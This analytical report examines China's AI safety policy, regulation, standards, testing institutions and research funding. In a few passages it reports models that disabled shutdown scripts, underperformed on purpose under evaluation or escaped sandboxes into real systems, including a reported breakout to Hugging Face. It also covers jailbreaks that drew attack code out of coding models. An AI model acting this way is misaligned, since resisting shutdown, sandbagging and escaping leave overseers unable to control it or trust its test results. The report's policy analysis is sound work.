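A second clause on AI, in a different section of the plenum decision, calls for better mechanisms to develop and manage generative AI. The day after the decision appeared, Hutong Research, a consultancy, pointed out that this clause belongs to a passage on cyberspace that is mostly about news propaganda and online opinion. It concluded that Beijing still saw AI governance as a matter of content, but it did not discuss the safety clause. China Media Project mentioned both clauses and treated the supervision system as a means of managing generative AI.

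Sheehan disagreed. He wrote that one can "say with confidence" that the safety clause does not refer to the content that generative AI produces, because the party dealt with that elsewhere. This is the better reading, since the drafters had little need to address content again in a clause that appears alongside items on floods and contaminated food.

Hutong Research bases its argument on regulatory history as well as the position of the clauses. It traces the habit of treating AI as part of cyberspace to party guidelines from 2020, and argues that success in regulating online content has made policymakers and regulators likely to approach AI the same way. Party officials can also easily picture the danger of a chatbot saying something politically unacceptable. Even if the leaders had public safety in mind, the officials who carry out the clause may tighten control of content.

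The same habits could also help with other risks. Ng noted that developers must already assess their models' safety before they can register them with the state, and that regulators could add a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Sheehan (2026) reports in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that regulators have used the tools they built for information control to label AI-generated content, restrict companion chatbots and develop safeguards for AI agents.

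The plenum decision is therefore good evidence that the leaders consider AI a hazard to the public, but it gives little indication of which hazard they have in mind. Ng called it one of the strongest public signals that China's top leaders were concerned about AI safety, which seems fair. But the party might have written the same 12 characters whether it feared loss of control, large-scale accidents, cyberattacks or unemployment.

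The leaders also remained interested in content. On 28 November 2025 the Politburo held another study session, this one on governing the "internet ecosystem" (Hu 2025, *Xi Jinping*). The headline of the readout was a call for a clean and upright cyberspace.

### The next five-year plan

In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Beijing Institute of Technology's *2025年 12月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2025), a study pack for party members, contains the recommendations and Xi's explanation of them. The committee wants China to strengthen AI governance and improve the relevant laws and regulations, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines. Xi had listed the same four items in the same order in April. The committee's sentence on governance omits the systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response that Xi had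 also called for, and it follows a much longer passage on using AI throughout the economy.

The recommendations mention AI again in their chapter on national security, which lists it among the emerging fields where China should build up its capabilities, along with data, biology, nuclear technology, outer space and the deep sea. This gives ministries a reason to plan for AI as a separate security problem. But the committee did not specify which risks it meant, and "national security" could cover a shortage of foreign chips as easily as a dangerous model. The recommendations repeat the direction of the previous two years and are no more precise about it.

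### The same warnings, at home and abroad

Most of the warnings that China gives foreigners also appear in texts for its own officials, but not always from equally senior people.

| Idea | In texts for Chinese officials | In texts for foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Ethical norms from a science ministry committee, 2021 | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023; Xi in Shanghai, 2026 |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Politburo readout, 2025 | Xi in Shanghai, 2026 |
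| AI as a public good | Politburo readout, 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 |
| Loss of control | Technical frameworks since 2024, but neither Politburo readout | Xi in Shanghai, 2026 |
| Catastrophic harm | Revised technical framework, 2025, but neither Politburo readout | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
| Restraint in competition | Neither Politburo readout | Ding at Davos, 2025 |

The first three rows are evidence against the idea that the warnings are meant only for foreign audiences. As Sheehan noted, the call to keep AI "always under human control" was in the domestic norms two years before Xi made it internationally. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI, quotes Xi's call in Shanghai for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He had given the Politburo nearly the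 same list 15 months earlier.

Xi may have picked up the phrase "public good" from scientists. In July 2024 the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-affiliated institute, and policy advisers published a report on AI safety as a global public good. According to Sheehan, they meant that governments should pay for risk-assessment tools and share them. Xi applied the term to AI as a whole rather than to safety research.

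The experts who write technical guidance are more explicit than the leaders about the most extreme dangers. The revised *anquan* framework of 2025 includes a warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training takes in knowledge with military uses. "Loss of control" here means that terrorists might obtain the knowledge, whereas Xi's phrase in Shanghai seems to refer to losing control of the AI itself.

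Other official and semi-official documents are more cautious. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the government's white paper on arms control raises the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals, but not other ways AI could help with weapons or cyberattacks. A major state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could escape human control, but gives the problem medium-to-low priority because it considers loss of control unlikely in the near term. That ranking may explain why leaders rarely mention the danger in their speeches. It would also be a sincere position, though a less worried one than the Bletchley Declaration suggests.

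The clearest mismatch is over competition. Three months after Ding's warning in Davos (also reported in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025), Xi told the Politburo to "seize this critical moment and win superiority" in AI (CSET's translation). This isn't quite a contradiction, because a government can want both to win a race and to have rules for it. But officials who relied on the readout would have learned only that they should win. Sheehan writes that Chinese scholars and policy advisers often repeat an old party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and nothing in the readout challenged that view.

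Some statements reach both domestic and foreign audiences. Xinhua published an English version of the 2025 readout, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), within days, and its last paragraph is about cooperation with other countries. The 2018 readout is the better example of what leaders tell officials when they expect few foreign readers, because official media gave much less detail about it in English than in Chinese. Its language on risk is also milder than the 2025 readout's. Officials will have read Xi's Shanghai speech as guidance too, since he gave it in China as the party's leader.

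### What a readout leaves out

If a readout doesn't mention a danger, that is only weak evidence that nobody discussed it, because party editors decide what goes in and leave out almost everything the expert said. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured the Politburo in 2018. Three years later he co-wrote a paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence, which argued that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Xinhua's account of his lecture is a single sentence, so outsiders can't tell whether he raised such risks with the Politburo. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the most extreme risks were on the agenda in 2025. Toner allowed that the leaders might not want to give the newer issues a central place in front of an outside audience.

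A slogan does not guarantee a law or a budget. After the 2025 session, Wagner and Zhou doubted that Xi's words would speed anything up, because the agencies that write standards already had detailed plans. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers some measures that followed in the next months, including a standard for AI emergencies and a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law, though the standard may already have been in development before the session.

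The government announced in June 2023 that it would draft a general AI law. By October 2024, according to Ng, a senior official of the national legislature had suggested that he preferred applying existing rules flexibly and trying out policies locally. As late as August 2026, Sun Xiaobo told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its work on AI legislation.

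## What Chinese law requires of AI developers

China has not yet passed an AI law, so its developers mainly have to follow regulations from the CAC and the ministries. Some of these regulations can keep a product off the market, which makes them stronger evidence of the government's priorities than any speech. How much they reveal about what the government fears depends on what a company has to prove before it can launch a product.

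### The 2023 rules for generative AI

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT appeared. The first duty in Article 4 is to uphold "core socialist values", the party's official list of 12 virtues, including prosperity, harmony and patriotism. The same clause bans output that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. It also bans terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information. The article's other clauses cover discrimination, intellectual property, personal rights and accuracy.

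The Measures apply only to services for the public in China. They do not cover a model, however powerful, that a company, university or laboratory builds and uses only internally. This exemption is sensible if the danger is in what the public reads, but it leaves a gap if the model itself is dangerous. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) mentions an incident in July 2026 in which agents that had escaped from an evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. If a Chinese laboratory's agents did the same during a test, the laboratory would probably break other laws, but not the Measures.

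Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" must also undergo a security assessment and file with the CAC. The phrase comes from older rules on online platforms, and regulators apply it to almost any public chatbot. In practice, filing (备案, *bei'an*, "putting on record") works like a licence, because companies wait until their service is on the CAC's list before they launch it. The list had 302 services at the end of 2024. An app that uses a model already on the list needs only a lighter registration with a local office. Regulators can warn a provider that breaks the Measures, order it to correct the fault or make it suspend the service.

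### One chatbot's way through the filing process

The Measures do not define how safe a model must be. TC260 set criteria in February 2024 in its basic requirements for generative AI services, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over their role in November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, so companies have no direct legal duty to meet it, but they use it to prepare the assessment that the binding Measures require. The figures below come from CSET's translation of the 2024 text. The national standard developed out of that text, but its numbers may differ slightly.

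Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a chatbot and wants to offer it to the public.

1. The company checks its training data. It discards any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the rest, of which at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. It compiles a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which must cover all 31 risks in the appendix to the requirements.
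3. It puts at least 1,000 questions from the bank to the chatbot. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, so the chatbot may give up to 100 bad answers in 1,000.
4. It tests refusals with two more banks of at least 500 questions each. Out of 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%, or 285. Out of 300 that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5%, or 15.
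5. It sends its assessment, keyword list and test questions to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there and in Beijing can try the chatbot with questions of their own before the CAC lists it.
6. After the launch it monitors what users type, suspends those who repeatedly enter illegal material and retrains the model when it finds faults.

Because step 4 limits refusals, a chatbot cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether. It should answer some questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so the company has to train the model to give acceptable answers as well as to recognise the questions it should refuse.

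The 31 risks fall into five categories:

| Category | Number of risks | Examples | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | Mostly political |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health | Personal |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaks of trade secrets, unfair competition | Commercial |
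| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to privacy, reputation, or physical and mental health | Personal |
| Failures in specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in fields such as medicine | Reliability |

On this count, eight risks are political, five commercial, 16 personal and two about reliability. None is catastrophic. Counting eight as political is generous, because they include terrorist propaganda and incitement to ethnic hatred, which many democracies also restrict. But the count understates how much politics matters in the test. The bank of questions that a chatbot should refuse covers only political risks and discrimination, and the keyword list must include more terms for each political risk than for each kind of discrimination.

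The 2024 requirements do mention catastrophic dangers outside the list. They advise providers to be careful with AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to be especially alert to its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. They include no question bank or pass mark for these dangers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the national standards on generative AI that the government finalised in 2025 addressed current harms rather than frontier risks.

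### How often Chinese models refuse political questions

These rules affect how Chinese models answer questions about politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the topics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had individually blocked. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers.

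Pan and Xu found that the country where a developer was based made more difference to how often its models refused than the language of the question did, and that the gap between countries shrank on less sensitive questions. This is what one would expect if the developers were following political rules. Chinese training data might also explain part of the gap, since censors had removed much of the sensitive material from the Chinese internet before anyone trained a model on it, and models refused more often in Chinese than in English.

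Other tests produce much higher refusal rates because they use more provocative questions. Promptfoo, an American company that makes AI testing tools, tested DeepSeek's R1 with 1,360 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects for *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* (2025). The model refused about 85% of them. The prompts covered known taboos, so that figure can't be compared with the 36% in Pan and Xu's study.

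The refusals are good evidence that the political rules affect products, but they don't show whether officials also care about other dangers. A developer that can train a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen can use similar methods to train it to refuse questions about pathogens.

### What has widened since 2023

Binding rules now cover several harms that have little to do with political speech. Since September 2025, providers have had to add visible labels to AI-generated text, images, audio and video that might mislead people, and hidden labels to the files' metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels. These rules help combat fraud and impersonation, but they also help the state trace who made a piece of content.

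The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an AI clause that commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The clause is China's highest-ranking legal text on AI safety, but Concordia AI concluded that it created no new binding duties for companies.

The rules on human-like AI services, which the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They impose duties on services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", such as AI companions. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), providers may no longer offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and they need a parent's consent to serve children under 14. After publishing a draft, the agencies made it easier for companies to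 comply with parts of the rules unrelated to child protection. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user showed signs of suicidal thinking, but the final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact.

Ethics reviews could partly fill the gap that the Interim Measures leave for research, because a project can need approval even if the public will never use the result. The industry ministry and nine other institutions finalised rules on these reviews on 2 April. The rules require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. Institutions may hire an outside centre to do the review, but the same centre may not carry out both rounds for one project. Concordia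 AI expects the effect to depend on supporting standards, which will cover risk assessment and reviewers' skills.

The clearest official language on control applies to AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Standard. Under the policy, developers are to improve at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent and at recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. A policy of this kind gives developers general goals but no test to pass. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which would have legal force. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world.

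| Text | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Filing before public release |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Binding | Visible and hidden labels |
| Cybersecurity Law, AI clause, 2026 | Law, but no new duties for companies | A legal basis for safety supervision |
| Ethics review rules, 2026 | Binding | Review of projects before they begin |
| Rules on human-like services, 2026 | Binding | Protection of minors and vulnerable users |
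| National standard on generative AI, 2025 | Recommended, but used for filing | Question banks and pass marks |
| Agent policy, 2026 | Policy guidance | Interruption, recovery and human decisions |
| Agent safety standard | Mandatory once adopted; still a draft | Unknown |
| AI Safety Governance Frameworks, 2024–2026 | Voluntary | Loss of control and weapons |

### The missing AI law

China has no general AI law connecting these pieces. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the China University of Political Science and Law, and Nanjing University have each proposed one. The first two drafts are about 30 pages each. The Nanjing draft of April 2026 is only 13 pages because its lead author, Chen Kun, wants a short basic law alongside separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector.

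According to Concordia AI's summary, the Nanjing draft would ban using AI for terrorism, harm to national security or large-scale unlawful surveillance. It would also treat some systems as high-risk because of their capabilities, as many Western proposals for frontier AI do. Its list of capabilities includes "large-scale dissemination", "social mobilization" and "deep synthesis" (AI-generated imitations of people, sounds and scenes), but not help with weapons or the ability to evade human control. The scholars' high-risk category could be used to address catastrophic risk, but it largely reflects the concerns of internet regulators.

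The drafts have no official standing. In the same month, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that a systematic one was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that an official was still promising faster research on legislation in September, but that promise does not commit the government to passing a law. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China is more confident, arguing in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing's dismissive response to Amodei's call for a slowdown has led observers to overlook how much AI regulation the government is already planning.

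### Loss of control and biological misuse in the TC260 frameworks

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers catastrophic risk in far more detail than any binding rule does. The framework is voluntary, but the Carnegie Endowment thinks it may preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, and the framework's treatment of loss of control has changed each time.

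TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) treats loss of control only as a future possibility. Version 2.0 made "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" one of its governance principles. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Lab, in a commentary on the CAC's website, called this a "major leap" because the aim was now to keep the technology under human control. Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, an article by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards.

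The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), covers incidents that had already happened. It describes reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, performed worse on purpose when they detected an evaluation, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The framework says such behaviour makes AI systems harder to control and interrupt, and safety evaluations harder to trust. It also describes signs that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement, and raises the question of whether the pace and direction of that improvement could go beyond what people can predict or control.

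The framework also helps explain Xi's speech in Shanghai two months earlier, in which he distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks. TC260 uses both terms as headings. Its inherent risks include fabricated answers, unreliable safeguards, and models that deceive their testers or refuse instructions, while its secondary risks include the possibility that AI escapes human control altogether. If Xi was using the terms in the same way, his inherent risks include the failures that Western researchers call misalignment. The framework's principle on loss of control also repeats his call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, which puts a warning he gave to foreigners into guidance for domestic developers.

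The framework covered biological misuse from version 1.0, which warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0 attributed the danger to what models learn in training. The evidence that version 3.0 covers biological misuse is less direct. That version's principles include research into shared norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks", and a Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), says version 3.0 includes all the disasters that worry Americans.

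The CAC itself raised both dangers in September. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that get around sandboxes (isolated test environments) and safety limits and attack real production systems, according to The Standard. The 10 September issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) has the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks" (AIxBio means AI combined with biology). Because the CAC runs the filing system, it could turn such a warning into a test. But Chinese officials don't necessarily have Chinese models in mind. On 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

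The newest framework still covers the full range of *anquan*, from blocked supply chains to ideological security, as OhmyNews notes. Under its principles, promoting AI innovation and development is the "first priority", and regulators should tolerate mistakes in controlled trials. The framework does not specify which test result should stop a release.

TC260 is now trying to turn some of this into standards. It has set up an AI safety working group, WG9, and published a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one or two years. The report is mostly about practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI, which reported this, is a member of WG9, so it can follow the work closely but may also be inclined to view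 it favourably.

### Could the same machinery stop a dangerous model?

China's AI rules cover more than censorship. Most of the 31 listed risks are not political, and protecting children from virtual partners or reviewing research ethics does little to shield the party from criticism. But none of the binding rules described above requires a company to show, as a condition of release, that its model won't escape its operators or help someone build a biological weapon.

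Regulators could add such a test to the existing assessment, as Ng suggested. They already have the power to require it, because a company needs the CAC's listing. Companies also know how to build question banks and train models to refuse. If the government wanted to act quickly after an accident, it would not have to create a new agency first.

The present pass marks, however, would be too low for biological weapons. If these became a 32nd risk with an equal share of the 1,000 questions, about 31 would concern them. A chatbot that gave dangerous answers to all 31 and good answers to the rest would score about 97%, well above the 90% it needs. The refusal test is stricter. It covers 17 risks, so an 18th would account for about 17 of the 300 questions. A chatbot that answered all 17 would score just over 94% and narrowly fail, but one that answered only half of them would pass. These marks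 may be reasonable for insults and false rumours, where a few bad answers do limited harm. But a single complete answer about weapons could do serious harm, so regulators would need a separate pass mark close to 100% for them, and experts who could judge whether an answer was dangerous.

Loss of control would be harder to add, because question banks test a model's written answers, not the agent actions that create the danger. A model that behaves well when it detects a test could pass any list of prepared questions. Regulators would have to watch agents work in realistic simulations before a company used the model internally, and the Interim Measures don't apply that early. TC260 also acknowledges that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on open-weight models and that developers can't repair every copy. Taking a service off the CAC's list would not recall copies people had already downloaded.

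The filing system therefore gives China a head start on addressing the misuse of public chatbots, but much less of one on loss of control. The mandatory agent standard will be the best indication of whether regulators intend to close that gap. If it requires realistic tests and lets officials hold back products that fail them, it will be much stronger evidence of that intent than three voluntary frameworks. A standard made up mainly of rules on passwords and permissions would still make agents safer, but it would be weak evidence, because any government that wanted reliable software would adopt it.

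### What the texts cannot show about enforcement

The CAC publishes the services it has listed but not the applications it has turned down, so outsiders can't work out how many chatbots fail or why. Companies write many of the test questions themselves and know the pass marks in advance. A model can also change after filing, and outsiders can't tell from the text of a regulation how often officials recheck models.

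Practice could be stricter than the published rules. Officials may test models with secret questions, some of which may already concern weapons or cyberattacks. They can also delay a listing without giving a public reason. A company that expects this will remove more than the standard requires, which may be one reason Chinese models refuse so many political questions.

Outsiders can compare China's rules on political content with how Chinese models behave, as Pan and Xu did. They can also test the models for dangerous knowledge or disobedience, but a bad result would not show that officials had failed to enforce a rule, because no published rule sets a limit on either.

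## What China funds and which safety institutions it has built

Regulators can't limit a model's dangerous knowledge or disobedience until somebody can measure them. Measuring them takes specialists, laboratories and money that the government could spend on something else.

### An association without staff

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) represents China among the world's AI safety institutes. It debuted in February 2025 at a side event of an international AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and party documents.

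In their account, the push for a Chinese AI safety institute came from well-connected scientists and policy advisers. Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre, welcomed the idea of a Chinese one. A month later the party promised its AI *anquan* supervision system, which some observers took as a sign that top leaders supported the idea. Rival groups then founded institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that purported to represent the national body. The eventual solution was a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose between them.

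The members include BAAI, the Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Tsinghua University in Beijing is the centre of the network and provides its address and telephone number. The oddest member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which is also under the industry ministry and coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or advocate for industrial development.

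Several of the people involved have publicly warned of catastrophe. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, chaired the committee that put human control into China's 2021 ethical norms for AI. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been the association's main public voice. Their access to senior officials is probably more useful to them than the association.

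*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by the same three researchers in AI Frontiers in October 2025, reported that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. An NDRC official had publicly confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA, but its exact relationship with the government remained unclear.

The British and American institutes began as new government bodies with domestic work to do. They test models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities and do research, for example on "safety cases", which are developers' structured arguments that their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Britain's institute also launched a £15 million fund for outside research on alignment, with grants of up to £1 million, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. Both institutes also deal with foreign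 counterparts, but for CnAISDA such contacts are the main purpose. Some of its members test models, but they do so separately.

Singer and colleagues think the government supports CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, which would explain the association's outward focus. It gives China a seat in discussions outside the United Nations, China's usual choice of forum, without placing new burdens on Chinese developers. The lack of a Chinese website fits this explanation, since a body that meant to guide Chinese engineers would need one. The association's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", which is stronger language than the party has used at home. But a network without a budget costs the government very little, so CnAISDA is weak evidence that Beijing would make sacrifices for safety, though it is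 better evidence that worried scientists can get official approval.

### CAICT and the ranking of risks

Other institutions do most of China's testing, and CAICT is probably the most important of them. It also helps write national standards and organises companies' safety commitments. Jeffrey Ding wrote in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that he had once checked three prominent Chinese safety benchmarks and found that only CAICT's still had regular updates.

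In November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety with a method for deciding which risks governments and companies should deal with first. It uses three variables: how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. Concordia AI summarised the results:

| Priority | Reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious and likely, and already present in current systems | None given |
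| Medium | Less serious, but likely and based on mature technology | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium to low | Extremely serious, but unlikely soon and based on immature technology | AGI that becomes self-aware or escapes control |
| Low | Limited in scope, or still at the trial stage | New applications that are still proofs of concept |

CAICT therefore ranks a chatbot that leaks data above the loss of human control. The ranking is reasonable if little can be done yet about a technology that doesn't exist, and CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It is harder to defend as a way of weighing harm, because a loss of control that did a million times as much damage as a data leak would deserve more attention even if it were a thousandth as likely. CAICT also made its ranking before the sandbox escapes of 2026 and the CAC's warnings about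 them.

CAICT's tests of coding models were more practical. It tested 15 open-source models from three Chinese companies for mistakes such as faulty code and for whether they would help attackers. It rated two as high-risk, nine as medium-risk, three as low-risk and one as "controllable". People without expert skills obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real damage without any changes. When testers used more advanced ways to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. CAICT is a state body, and its publication of these figures shows that it does more than promote leading Chinese companies.

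The report does not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had publicly stressed these dangers. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

### Shanghai and Beijing

The Shanghai AI Lab comes closer to foreign practice. It is a government-backed laboratory whose main purpose is to advance Chinese AI, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) already described several of its projects as highly relevant to a safety institute's work. One was SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that includes whether a model will help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

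In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks and used it to assess Chinese and foreign models. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese testers had previously paid little attention to whether a model might deceive people strategically or help spread biological and other weapons. The laboratory ran its tests on Inspect, software from the British institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese testers were becoming more like British and American ones in the risks they studied and the methods they used.

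The laboratory also worked with two other institutions on PACEbench, a test of whether models can carry out realistic cyberattacks. Earlier tests often gave a model one isolated weakness to exploit. PACEbench uses several computers, without identifying the vulnerable ones, and adds real defences. The seven models in the study completed some of the simple tasks, did much worse in the larger networks and never got past the defences. The researchers concluded in 2025 that such models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion is already out of date, given the escapes that TC260's 2026 framework describes, but the test method should remain useful for longer.

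Beijing has two institutions of its own. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) brings researchers together and does some safety testing, but it also trains models. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in March 2025, which probably makes American specialists more cautious about working with it. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which serves the city, has a narrower focus. Its director, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. The institute appears to test Chinese models, though Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear.

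Failing one of these tests seems to have few formal consequences. CAICT invited companies to register for its first evaluations of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a developer that expects a bad result can presumably choose not to register. A poor rating may embarrass a company or put off customers. But the research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that Chinese law imposes no duties based on a model's capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

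### What the paper counts measure

Concordia AI's yearly report, *State of AI Safety in China*, is the main source on how much safety research the country produces. It counts technical papers from Chinese institutions on frontier AI safety, a category Concordia AI defines itself. The category includes work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, on misuse in biology and chemistry, on whether models seek power, and on detecting deception.

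| Edition | Papers per month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Nearly 15, on average over six months | 11 |
| 2025 | 26 on average, up from 11 a year earlier | About three times as many |
| July 2026 | 57 in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025 | 28 |

The figures come from *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025) and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

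Concordia AI's figures are not consistent across editions. The first edition reported nearly 15 papers a month, but the second started from 11, so Concordia AI must have changed either the period or the counting rule. The newest figures are for single months, which can be unusually high or low because researchers rush to meet conference deadlines. The number of key groups appears to have tripled from 11 and then dropped to 28, which may only mean that the definition of "key" became stricter. Output clearly rose over two years, by about fourfold or fivefold depending on the starting point.

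More papers don't necessarily mean more concern in the government. Professors choose many of their own topics, and work on safety is now a good way to publish internationally. Chinese research on AI as a whole may also have grown quickly, in which case safety's share of it would have risen less than the number of papers. A count also gives a minor benchmark the same weight as a major discovery, and it doesn't measure whether any developer used the results. Rebecca Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's forum that it was important to watch whether Xi's speech in Shanghai would speed up technical safety research. The April figure is from three months before the speech, so it can't be used to judge whether that happened.

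Concordia AI also has a stake in the field it measures. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* describes it as a consultancy, and it belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety. It wrote the frontier risk framework with the Shanghai AI Lab, which co-authored about one in ten of the papers Concordia AI counted. Its staff also contributed to a paper on AI deception led by Peking University. It therefore needs good relations with officials and benefits if the field looks active. But few outsiders could assemble the same data, and Concordia AI does publish bad news. It headlined its May 2026 report on model risks with the finding that safety against loss of control was stagnating.

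### Where the money goes

The National Natural Science Foundation of China distributes a large part of the country's public money for basic research. In January 2026 it listed 17 major research plans, one of them on "interpretable and generalizable" AI, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026). Interpretability means the ability to work out why a model produced a particular answer, and CSET's researchers class investment in it as a costly signal. But the topics in this plan include neural networks with built-in geometric symmetry and generative models that follow the laws of physics, which have more to do with accurate science than with keeping AI under control.

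Another of the foundation's calls focused on using AI for scientific discovery, in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing, and offered fairly small individual grants (University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026)). In June the foundation also invited proposals on AI's economic and social effects and possible policy responses, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Department of Management Sciences Emergency Management Project Phase II* (2026). This is a kind of risk research, but it is closer to the party's worries about employment than to concerns about losing control of AI.

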